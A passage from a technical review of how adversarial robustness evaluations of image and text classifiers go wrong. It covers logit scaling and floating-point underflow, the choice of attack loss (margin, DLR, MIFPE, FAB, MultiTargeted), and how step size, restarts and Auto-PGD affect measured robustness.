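| Standard adversarial training | 3.66 | 52.5% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| NTT's own defence | 4.34 | 50.9% | 51.5% | 49.4% |

With gaps this small, GAIRAT's gradients are far from underflowing. At α = 1 its wrong classes have fairly similar probabilities, so the attack pushes towards many of them at once. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the average gap to 2.6, not far from the gap of standard adversarial training at α = 1. The same factor raises the gap of standard adversarial training to about 37, well past the point (around 17) where 32-bit arithmetic loses the true-class term. This would explain why the same factor strengthens the attack on GAIRAT and weakens it on the other model. The calculation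 is rough, because the averages include already misclassified images and hide large differences between images.

The margin loss provides a second check. It targets only the runner-up class, as cross-entropy does at a large α in exact arithmetic. If direction is the problem, the margin loss should do far better than cross-entropy against GAIRAT and only slightly better against standard adversarial training. It does better by 22 points against GAIRAT and by 2.5 points against standard adversarial training.

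GAIRAT's weighting formula may explain the small gaps. Cross-entropy training normally keeps widening the gap on an image after the network has learned to classify it. GAIRAT gives an image almost no weight if the network still classifies it correctly after ten steps of PGD, so easy images end up with small gaps too. The NTT team saw this in its histograms. Standard adversarial training produced one group of images with large gaps and one with small gaps, while GAIRAT produced a single sharp peak near zero.

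The cross-entropy gradient is also smaller for GAIRAT and MAIL than for the other methods, and the NTT researchers suggest that this is why both resist PGD. PGD does not use the overall size of the gradient, so a small gradient alone would not stop it. But if the gradient is small because the pulls towards different wrong classes cancel out, its direction would be a poor guide for the attack too. GAIRAT may encourage this because it trains the network only against PGD with cross-entropy at α = 1. Counting the zeros in GAIRAT's gradients would show whether rounding plays any part, but Hitaj and colleagues relied on a count for a different model.

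In their conclusion, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conceded that GAIRAT resists PGD very well but "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks". They added that nobody can expect training against one attack to protect against all others. This describes the method's limits fairly but does not justify the original comparison. The logit scaling attack obeys the same pixel limit and uses the same white-box access as ordinary PGD, so any claim of robustness under that threat model has to cover it.

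They also reported 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack for a variant of the method trained with 500,000 additional images and examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack. The method it was built on used the same additional images without the reweighting and had reached 59.53%, so the reweighting and the extra attack together added about a tenth of a percentage point.

Without those additions, GAIRAT does worse than standard adversarial training, the method it was meant to improve. In the NTT comparison, GAIRAT had 37.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on the small CIFAR-10 network, while standard adversarial training had 48.0%. On a larger network, the figures were 41.8% and 51.9%. GAIRAT also did worse on CIFAR-100 and on a dataset of house-number photos. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, likewise found that GAIRAT and MAIL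 are robust to PGD but do poorly against the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack.

PGD with cross-entropy exaggerated the robustness of one method and also ranked training methods in the wrong order. The NTT team compared seven of them on the small network. Except for MMA, their ranking under AutoAttack is the exact reverse of their ranking under PGD, so a researcher who used PGD to choose among the other six would have picked the least robust.

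### Overconfident and underconfident text classifiers

An attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel in an image, so most attacks on text try replacement words or misspellings and measure how the model's probabilities change. If the probabilities barely change, the attacker cannot tell which replacements are helping.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* shows how much the scale of a model's outputs can inflate its apparent robustness. The researchers trained the language model DeBERTa to sort film reviews into positive and negative, then changed only its softmax temperature. The predictions stayed the same, so any gain in robustness had to be false. When the temperature made the model extremely confident, accuracy rose from 17.82% to 54.35% under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, and from 20.11% to 65.60% under DeepWordBug,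 which alters individual characters. Extreme underconfidence raised accuracy less, to 20.98% under TextFooler and 32.18% under DeepWordBug.

Film reviews have only two classes here, so the attack cannot spread its effort over several wrong classes, as it can with images. The probability of the true class also rises and falls with the logit gap at any temperature. In exact arithmetic, an attack that ranks candidate texts only by this probability would therefore produce the same ranking at every temperature. Rounding creates ties, although attacks that combine several scores could also be affected in other ways.

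The underconfident model's average confidence in its own prediction was 50.00007%. The signal is coarse because 32-bit arithmetic has only about a dozen distinct values between this average and 50%. The overconfident model's average confidence was 99.98%, and for many texts its probability would round to exactly 1.

Developers can produce the same effect by accident. Danskin Descent Direction, or DDi-AT, is a form of adversarial training that had shown promise on images. When the team adapted it to text, the resulting model was nearly always close to 100% confident. They traced this to a step that normalises the gradients during training. Adding only that step to ordinary training, without any adversarial examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.22%.

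An attacker can undo the effect by choosing a different temperature for the search. The team tested two ways to find one:

- **Calibration** uses a set of labelled texts and picks the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on them. This brings the model's confidence roughly into line with how often it is right. The attacker only needs the model's outputs on ordinary texts.
- **Direct optimisation** runs an attack at one temperature after another and keeps the one that leaves the lowest accuracy. The team used DeepWordBug for this, with a search method that narrows down the best value in a few rounds. It takes longer and sends many similar queries, which the operator of an online service might notice.

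As in the logit scaling attack, the team tested the resulting texts on the original model. The results under TextFooler were as follows.

| Classifier | Original temperature | After calibration | After direct optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82% | not needed | not needed |
| Same model, made overconfident | 54.35% | 17.82% | 17.82% |
| Same model, made underconfident | 20.98% | 21.89% | 17.82% |
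| DDi-AT | 56.54% | 18.36% | 18.88% |

DDi-AT's lead over ordinary training shrank from almost 39 points to about half a point, well within the variation between training runs. Against DeepWordBug, its accuracy fell from 66.73% to 22.89%, leaving a lead of under three points. Calibrating the temperature failed on the underconfident model, apparently because the search did not go far enough, but optimising it directly worked. Adversarial texts made on the ordinary model also fooled DDi-AT to some extent, though they lowered its accuracy less than either temperature method.

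Both corrections need the logits, or probabilities precise enough to recover them. An attacker who sees only probabilities rounded to 0 and 1 cannot recover the lost information by changing the temperature. Overconfidence could therefore hinder an attacker with limited access, but it gives no protection against one who has the weights.

The same paper found a smaller benefit that remained after calibration. The team trained models at T = 200, used them at temperature 1, and let the attacker calibrate. Accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83%, compared with 18.79% for the same training at T = 1. Under DeepWordBug it was 35.18%, compared with 21.11%. Clean accuracy dropped by one percentage point. High temperatures also helped when the team combined them with four existing methods of adversarial training, except against an attack that the model had already seen in training.

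Why this works is unclear. The team suggests that training at a high temperature pushes the logits of different classes further apart, which makes the predicted class harder to change. But multiplying all the logits by 200 also pushes them apart, and it leaves every adversarial text as effective as before. If the gain is real, the training must have changed how the model responds to words, beyond making its outputs larger. The team chose the temperature for these tests by calibration rather than direct optimisation, so a better temperature might still reduce the gain. The results also varied between runs, with a spread of about 4.6 points for the TextFooler figure.

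### Training image classifiers at high temperature

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained image classifiers at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and used them at temperature 1. They did not use the teacher or soft labels of defensive distillation, and their main experiments did not include adversarial training. They tested a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger image collection. They attacked the models with 20-step PGD and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, both with the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255.

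| Network | Training temperature | Clean accuracy | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| Convolutional | 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| Convolutional | 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| Convolutional | 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |
| Transformer | 1 | 98.29% | 0% | 31.69% |
| Transformer | 10 | 98.06% | 89.07% | 31.89% |
| Transformer | 100 | 98.07% | 97.87% | 38.26% |

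The convolutional network trained at T = 100 has at most 37.32% robust accuracy, the figure in the Carlini-Wagner column. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so the lower of the two results applies. If the higher result, 94.29%, were correct, the network would beat the top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard by 19 points with no loss of clean accuracy.

Even that figure greatly overstates robustness. On the undefended networks trained at T = 1, PGD found an adversarial example for every image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack failed on 19.19% of the images for one network and 31.69% for the other. A well-run attack with the margin loss should easily fool an undefended network, so the Carlini-Wagner attack probably had too few iterations or poor settings. The rise in accuracy from 19% to 37% under this attack is therefore not evidence that the networks became more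 robust.

Xuan and colleagues ran all attacks at temperature 1 and concluded that the "attack gradients are not attenuated". But the gradients shrink because the temperature changes between training and testing. A network trained at T = 100 learns logits that are roughly 100 times larger, as Carlini and Wagner had measured nine years earlier, and an attack at temperature 1 uses those enlarged logits.

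The convolutional network's measured accuracy under attack jumped from 0.56% at T = 10 to 91.09% at T = 30, which also points to underflow. Suppose an image has a logit gap of 5 after training at T = 1, and the gap grows in proportion to T. It would be 50 at T = 10 and 150 at T = 30. In 32-bit arithmetic the whole gradient vanishes at a gap of about 103, so PGD would still have a gradient to follow at T = 10 but not at T = 30. Xuan and colleagues instead attribute the jump to better training, and show plots in which images of the same class form tighter clusters at high temperatures. Tighter clusters may well explain the slight improvement in clean accuracy, but they would not obviously cause such an abrupt change under attack.

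They claim the improvement only for untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong answer. But a network that resists every untargeted attack must also resist every targeted one within the same perturbation limit, because a successful targeted attack also produces a wrong answer.

Targeted attacks would in fact be a good test here, because large logits do not make their gradient vanish. A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy for the target class $t$, whose gradient is

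$$\nabla_x(-\log p_t) = \alpha\Big[\sum_k p_k\, \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_t\Big]$$

When the network is almost certain of the true class $y$, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so the gradient is approximately $\alpha\, \nabla_x (z_y - z_t)$. Stepping against it raises the target's logit relative to the true one, however large the gap is. The software must compute the loss directly from the logits, because if it first rounds $p_t$ to zero and then takes the logarithm, the gradient is lost again. This may be why an older targeted attack failed on defensively distilled networks.

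Dividing the logits by the training temperature during the attack would be an equally simple check. The text classifiers trained at T = 200 kept a modest advantage after a similar correction, so some benefit is possible for images too. But both image networks trained at T = 1 without adversarial training had 0% accuracy under PGD, so most of the 94.29% would probably disappear.

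## Which loss should an attack maximise?

An attack succeeds when a wrong class has a higher logit than the true class, but PGD can only follow the gradient of a loss, and the common losses have gradients that point in different directions. The table compares five of these losses for an image that the model still classifies correctly. The logits are sorted in descending order, so $z_{(1)}$ belongs to the true class and $z_{(2)}$ to the runner-up, with $\Delta = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$.

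| Loss | Formula | Effect of multiplying the logits by α | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $\log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_{(1)}$ | Changes the direction of the gradient and can erase it | Very large or very small gaps |
| Margin | $z_{(2)} - z_{(1)}$ | None on the PGD step | A class other than the runner-up is easier to reach |
| DLR | $-\dfrac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$ | None | As for the margin loss; undefined for two classes |
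| MIFPE | Cross-entropy of $z/\Delta$ | None | Some models on which scale is not the problem |
| T-MIFPE | Cross-entropy of $t^* z/\Delta$ | None | As for MIFPE |

### Margin loss and DLR

The margin loss uses two logits, those of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the other eight classes don't affect the step unless one of them becomes the highest-scoring wrong class. Multiplying the logits by a positive α multiplies every entry of the gradient by α, which doesn't change the signs. The signs would be lost only if the logits were so small that their gradients underflowed.

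The three-class example used earlier shows how an attack can fail when its loss leaves out the other classes. The logits are 4 for the true class, 2 for the runner-up and 1 for the third class, and brightening one pixel raises them at rates of 2, 1 and 4. If those rates stay constant, the runner-up's logit equals the true class's when the pixel is 2 units darker, and the third class's does when it is 1.5 units brighter. If the pixel can change by at most 1.6 units, only brightening it can produce an adversarial example. PGD with the margin loss starts by darkening the pixel, because that narrows the gap between the true class and the runner-up, and it stops at the limit with the runner-up still 0.4 behind. With a random starting point, the attack succeeds only if the third class's logit is already above the runner-up's there, which happens about 40% of the time.

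Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) so that neither multiplying the logits by a constant nor adding a constant to them changes the loss. For a correctly classified image it lies between −1 and 0. Writing $r$ for the ratio $(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})/(z_{(1)} - z_{(3)})$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{1}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}\Big[\nabla_x\big(z_{(2)} - z_{(1)}\big) - r\,\nabla_x\big(z_{(3)} - z_{(1)}\big)\Big]$$

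The first term is the margin gradient. The second lowers the third class's logit relative to the true class's, whereas cross-entropy would raise it. So in the example, DLR also darkens the pixel and fails in the same way. As the runner-up's logit approaches the true class's, $r$ shrinks towards zero and DLR behaves like the margin loss.

DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-largest logit. A two-class model has none, and using the second-largest instead would make the numerator and denominator equal. The loss would then be −1 everywhere, with no gradient to follow. For a two-class task such as sorting film reviews, the margin loss is the natural choice.

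A targeted version aims at one chosen class $t$:

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

With the original denominator, choosing the class with the third-largest logit as the target would again give a constant loss of −1. Averaging the third- and fourth-largest logits avoids this, so the targeted version needs at least four classes.

### Letting the loss set its own scale

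Cross-entropy takes every class into account, and a good logit scale removes its main weakness. Yu and Xu's rescaled version, MIFPE ("minimise the impact of floating-point errors"), holds the scaled gap at 1. The software must treat Δ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, the loss on a two-class model would be constant and its gradient zero.

Yu and Xu chose the value 1 by experiment. Yu and colleagues looked for a theoretical optimum and called the result T-MIFPE. They multiply the logits by $c = t/\Delta$, so that the scaled gap is $t$, and let $p$ be the top class's probability at that scale. Their bound on the relative rounding error has $c(1-p)$ in its denominator, the same factor that sets the size of the cross-entropy gradient, so the bound is smallest when $c(1-p)$ is largest. This product is small when $c$ is small, and also when $c$ is large because $1-p$ shrinks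 exponentially, so the maximum lies in between.

To find it, let $d_j = z_{(1)} - z_j$ be the distance of class $j$ below the top logit, and define

$$B = \sum_j e^{-c d_j}, \qquad D = \sum_j d_j\, e^{-c d_j}$$

Then $p = 1/B$, and the derivative of $B$ with respect to $c$ is $-D$. It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dc}\Big[c\Big(1 - \frac{1}{B}\Big)\Big] = 1 - \frac{1}{B} - \frac{cD}{B^2}$$

Setting this to zero and multiplying by Δ gives the published formula, apart from a change of sign convention:

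$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\, B\,(B-1)}{D}$$

The formula is an equation that $t^*$ must satisfy, not an explicit solution, because $B$ and $D$ both depend on $c$, and therefore on $t$. A program has to solve it numerically. Yu and colleagues describe the underlying function as linear in $t$, but this cannot be right, since the function contains exponentials of $t$.

With two classes the equation becomes simple. There, $B = 1 + e^{-t}$ and $D = \Delta e^{-t}$, so

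$$t^* = 1 + e^{-t^*}$$

Starting from 1 and substituting repeatedly gives 1.37, 1.25, 1.29, and settles at about 1.28. MIFPE fixes the value at 1, where $c(1-p)$ is only about 3% below its maximum. More classes can move the optimum. It is about 2.10 if nine wrong classes tie for second place, and about 1.27 in the ten-class example that Yu and colleagues plot, where the runner-up is 0.2 behind and the third class 1.3 behind.

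The argument for T-MIFPE uses a worst-case bound, which is a poor guide to typical rounding errors, so both versions probably help mainly through the weights they give to the wrong classes. With $t = 1$, a class twice as far behind the top class as the runner-up gets 37% of the runner-up's weight, whatever the scale of the model's logits.

### FAB measures distances instead

The fast adaptive boundary attack, or FAB, does not maximise a loss at all. It looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. At each iteration, it treats the network as linear around the current image and estimates how far away the boundary with each wrong class $i$ is. When the limit applies to the largest pixel change, the estimate is

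$$\text{distance}_i = \frac{|z_i - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)\|_1}$$

FAB moves towards the nearest estimated boundary, with a pull towards the original image. Once it has crossed, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original image and tries to cross again closer to it. Multiplying the logits by α multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the estimated distance to the boundary by α, so the distance stays the same. Croce and Hein prove that the whole attack returns the same image at any logit scale.

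Dividing by the gradient also changes which class the attack picks. In the three-class example, the estimated distances are 2 for the runner-up and 1.5 for the third class, so FAB picks the third class, brightens the pixel and succeeds.

FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% on the CIFAR-10 defence whose logits had to be divided by a million before PGD worked. PGD reduced it to 2.5%, even with that rescaling and a larger step size.

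FAB still depends on useful gradients. Croce and Hein report that it found no adversarial examples against a defence whose outputs jump as the image changes, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%. Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the model's scores, reduced accuracy to 20.44%. FAB's original form also computes a gradient for every class at every iteration, which takes a lot of computation with a thousand classes.

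### The losses side by side

In their 100-iteration comparison, Yu and colleagues tested all five losses on 15 CIFAR-10 models, reducing the step size from 16 colour levels to zero during each run. Seven of these models show the range of results. AutoAttack's figures, which come from at least 4,900 iterations, are included for reference.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
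|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, extra training data | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.18% | 60.51% | 60.60% | 60.10% | 60.09% | 60.04% |
| Adversarial training, stopped early | 56.85% | 55.22% | 55.97% | 53.67% | 53.66% | 53.42% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
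| Level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| MMA | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

For 14 of the 15 models, the best and worst of the five losses differ by 1.6 to 3.3 points. On the level sets model, they differ by 39 points. Even a gap of two or three points is large enough to reorder defences with similar leaderboard scores.

T-MIFPE comes within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every model except MMA, with a small fraction of the computation. Its advantage over MIFPE is at most 0.19 points, as expected if the optimum is usually near 1.

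Yu and colleagues also tested GAMA-PGD, an attack that Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues introduced in 2020. It adds a term to the margin loss to find better gradient directions. In the results from Yu and colleagues, GAMA-PGD beat T-MIFPE on four of the five models for CIFAR-100 and the larger ImageNet photographs, although they write that T-MIFPE improves on it across all models. On one ImageNet model, GAMA-PGD left 29.72% accuracy, compared with 30.08% for T-MIFPE. On the level sets model, however, it left 79.69%, more than cross-entropy did, which suggests that GAMA-PGD is also sensitive to scale.

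The margin loss beat DLR on all 15 CIFAR-10 models, but Croce and Hein's earlier results were more favourable to DLR. Across 43 models and several versions of PGD, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. Their collection included many more defences with misleading gradients, and those defences determine the worst-case result.

On handwritten digits, switching between the five losses changed the result by less than a point for each of five models, but AutoAttack's result was up to 3.7 points lower than T-MIFPE's. A better loss helped little because the search itself was missing adversarial examples.

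### Attacking each wrong class in turn

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) is designed to push the decision boundary as far as possible from each training image. The MMA model has 47.05% accuracy under T-MIFPE, compared with 39.76% under AutoAttack. Logit scale cannot explain this gap, because PGD takes the same step at any scale with four of the five losses, and its results with all four overestimate robustness by at least seven points.

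The choice of target class explains much of the gap. On a different MMA network, Croce and Hein measured 50.26% robust accuracy using DLR with five random restarts. Nine runs of targeted DLR, one for each wrong class, reduced this to 41.74%, very close to AutoAttack's 41.44%. The four extra runs are unlikely to account for the 8.5-point difference.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain why separate targets help. Their MultiTargeted attack replaces the margin loss with $z_t - z_y$ and uses a new target $t$ at each restart. If the network is linear within the permitted region, each of these differences is also linear, so gradient ascent reaches its maximum from any starting point. The margin loss is the largest of these differences, so its surface has valleys between classes, and ordinary PGD can climb the wrong side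 of a valley, as in the three-class example. Gowal and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, MultiTargeted finds the best attack with $K - 1$ restarts, where $K$ is the number of classes.

In a test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes and a single input value, MultiTargeted with two restarts found an adversarial example whenever one existed. Ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded 96.16% of the time, and only 92.39% when just one wrong class was within reach. Ordinary attacks may therefore overestimate the robustness of good classifiers the most, because a good classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach.

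Real networks are only roughly linear, and the gains are smaller. With the same number of gradient computations, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy from 44.51% to 44.05% for the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, and from 53.70% to 53.07% for a TRADES model. On ImageNet, a network with added denoising layers appeared more robust than a standard one under ordinary PGD, but the two appeared about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

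MultiTargeted did slightly worse than ordinary PGD on a handwritten-digit classifier, leaving it with 88.43% accuracy compared with 88.21% under PGD. The classifier is far from linear near its test images, so repeated restarts on one loss were a better use of the compute.

Targeting every class also becomes impractical when there are a thousand. Gowal and colleagues therefore target only the wrong classes with the highest logits, and on ImageNet two targets were enough to beat ordinary PGD.

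### Imbalanced gradients

A loss can also fail when the target class is right. The margin gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the runner-up's logit and one that lowers the true class's logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the case where the two parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the true class's logit steeply and the runner-up's logit slightly. An attack that follows the margin gradient will then brighten the pixel. But if the runner-up's logit climbs rapidly once the pixel is dark enough, the only adversarial example may require darkening it.

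Ma and colleagues tested this by running 20 steps of PGD, with the same step size, on the full margin loss and on each of its two parts. Against standard adversarial training, the full loss worked better than either part alone. Against four other defences, raising only the runner-up's logit worked better than the full loss. This is direct evidence that the true-class part was misdirecting the attack in those four cases.

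Their margin decomposition attack uses this finding. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it maximises only one part of the margin loss, and it switches to the other part at the next restart. For the remaining 80 steps, it maximises the full loss. The table compares its results on three of the four defences with those of other attacks on the same models. All three defences train on adversarial examples but build them in unusual ways.

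| Defence | Margin loss | DLR | Margin decomposition | MultiTargeted | Targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.12% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 66.30% | 37.53% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.56% | 51.82% | 42.16% | 43.37% | 37.29% | 36.65% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.68% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 48.40% | 35.94% | 34.19% |

Attacking with the margin loss overestimates the robustness of adversarial interpolation by almost 37 points, even though logit scale does not affect this loss. More restarts barely helped. On 1,000 test images, PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each left accuracy at 70.70%. The usual signs of gradient masking were also missing. PGD beat both a one-step attack and examples transferred from other models, and it always succeeded when the limit on pixel changes was removed.

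Ma and colleagues suspect that label smoothing is one cause. This training method gives part of each label to the wrong classes, which encourages the network to score those classes alike and flattens their gradients. Adding it to ordinary training raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under margin decomposition was still 0%. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition fell from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the entire apparent gain was false. Ma and colleagues argue that MMA has a similar effect because it leaves an image's wrong classes at roughly equal distances.

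The size of the improvement from margin decomposition is harder to interpret, because the attack starts with steps of 16 colour levels, while the PGD and MultiTargeted attacks it was compared with used steps of 0.8 throughout. Targeted DLR also starts at 16 levels, through the automatic step sizes of Auto-PGD. The larger steps may be why targeted DLR did so much better than MultiTargeted on adversarial interpolation, although both attacked every wrong class. A fair test of the losses would use the same step sizes for all of them.

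AutoAttack already handles most of these cases. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of its four attacks with their own, the result did not fall by more than 0.4 points on any of 17 defences.

Mixing losses within a single run is a safeguard that takes less compute. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin losses are the most reliable on average but sometimes do worse than cross-entropy. Runs that combined cross-entropy with the margin loss or DLR were always stronger than runs with either loss alone, by 1.05 and 1.39 points on average. An evaluator with time for only one run could use a mixed loss or MIFPE. One with time for ten could run a targeted loss against each wrong class, which is likely to find more adversarial examples than repeating the same loss from new random starts, at least on photographs.

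## How do step size, iterations, restarts and averaging change the measured robustness?

PGD can miss adversarial examples even with a well-chosen loss, because the result also depends on the step size and the number of iterations and random restarts. For a defence that behaves randomly, the evaluator also has to choose how many random draws to average at each step.

### How far a pixel can travel

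A pixel value can move by at most $n\eta$ in $n$ steps of size $\eta$. The distance to the limit is ε from the original image, and up to 2ε if a random start puts the pixel at the opposite end of its range. Steps in opposite directions also cancel, so the pixel moves less if the gradient changes sign. For example, if the limit is 8 colour levels and the evaluator takes ten steps of 0.8 from the original image, a pixel reaches the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. A single step in the other direction leaves it 1.6 levels short.

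*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that PGD was weaker than the single-step fast gradient sign method on classifiers of cybersecurity data when its step size was 0.01, the largest perturbation limit divided by the number of steps. PGD grew stronger as the step size rose, and overtook the single-step attack at about 0.05. The paper treats the problem as specific to normalised tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to pixels. It also recommends a step equal to the limit divided by the number of steps, which means PGD can reach the limit only if it never changes direction.

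Large steps cause a different problem. A step of 2ε or more sends every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range, so the search visits only the corners of the permitted region. With a smaller fixed step, a pixel can still jump back and forth across its best value. Plain PGD computes each point from the previous one alone, so a run that returns to an earlier point repeats the same steps, and further iterations add nothing. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) saves computation by ending the attack when such a cycle appears.

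The number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few iterations at all but the smallest step sizes, which did not give better final results.

### Logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a defence whose apparent strength depended heavily on these settings. Their method adds a penalty to adversarial training when an image $x_i$ and its altered version $\tilde{x}_i$ produce different logits:

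$$J + \lambda\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(f(x_i),\, f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the usual training loss on a batch of $m$ images, $D$ is a distance between two sets of logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues hoped the penalty would make the network represent both versions of an image the same way. They also tried two methods that need less computation and no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing applies the penalty to random pairs of unaltered images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits.

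"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported 27.9% accuracy for its defence on ImageNet, under targeted white-box attacks that could change each pixel by up to 16 levels. Its version of adversarial training reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defence 1.5%. But the attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2 levels each, so a pixel could move at most 20 levels in total. That was enough to reach the limit from the original image, but not to cross the 32 levels between the lower and upper limits.

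Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a model released by the defence's developers. Raising the number of steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps. This targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model predict the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

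An ordinary network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this limit, but the attack on it converged in fewer steps. Logit pairing had made the loss surface bumpier and the search slower without removing the adversarial examples. The developers acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other, unreleased models, so the 27.9% and the 0.6% may have been measured on different networks.

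A second team tested all three methods on several datasets. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, compared three PGD settings:

- **Default:** 40 steps of 2.55 levels on MNIST, and 10 steps of 2 levels on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.
- **Longer:** 200 steps of 50 levels on MNIST, and 400 steps of 4 levels on the other two.
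- **Longer with restarts:** the same steps from 10,000 random starting points on MNIST, and from 100 on the other two.

The limit was 76.5 levels on MNIST and 16 on the other datasets.

| Dataset and training method | Default | Longer | Longer with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
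| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the logit method appears more robust than adversarial training under the default attack, but less robust under the longer one. Both the step size and the number of iterations change between the table's first two columns, so the table can't show which matters more. Mosbach and colleagues also varied the two settings on a grid for MNIST, and found that the default combination was a weaker attack against logit squeezing than a larger step with more iterations.

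The model trained with logit squeezing still had 54.1% accuracy on MNIST under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at nearby points instead of using the model's own gradients. A bumpy loss surface can make an estimated gradient unreliable too.

Adversarial logit pairing kept some robustness in these tests. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the strongest attack was 10.7%, compared with 6.7% and 7.3% for two versions of adversarial training. On MNIST, its best version led by less than two percentage points in a test on 1,000 images, with a standard error of about one point. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining advantage was real or a further effect of the distorted loss surface.

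### What restarts can and cannot fix

If one random start finds an adversarial example with probability $q$, then $r$ independent starts all fail with probability

$$(1-q)^r$$

If a single restart has a probability $q$ = 0.001 of finding an adversarial example for an image, 100 restarts miss it about 90% of the time, while 10,000 almost always find it. Mosbach and colleagues found images like this when they plotted the final loss of 10,000 restarts for individual digits. For some digits, only a few restarts reached a loss of 2.30. Above that value, which is −log 0.1, the true class has a probability below 10%, so at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability.

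The strongest MNIST attack computes two million gradients per image, compared with 40 for the default attack. Some of that computation may have made up for a poorly suited loss. Logit squeezing keeps the logits small, so the margin loss or a larger α, both of which strengthened the attack on GAIRAT, might have reduced the number of restarts needed.

Restarts barely change measured robustness when every start fails for the same reason, such as a gradient that has underflowed to zero. They also lower measured robustness for sound defences. For adversarial training on MNIST, it fell from 92.7% to 88.0%. A defence tested with one restart therefore has an unfair advantage over one tested with thousands.

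### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the evaluator no longer has to choose a step size. It begins with large steps to explore the permitted region and shrinks them when progress slows:

1. Set the step size η to 2ε, which is 16 levels at the usual CIFAR-10 limit.
2. Compute an ordinary PGD step, then combine three quarters of that move with one quarter of the previous move (momentum).
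3. Record the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since then.
5. After halving, return to the recorded point and continue from there.

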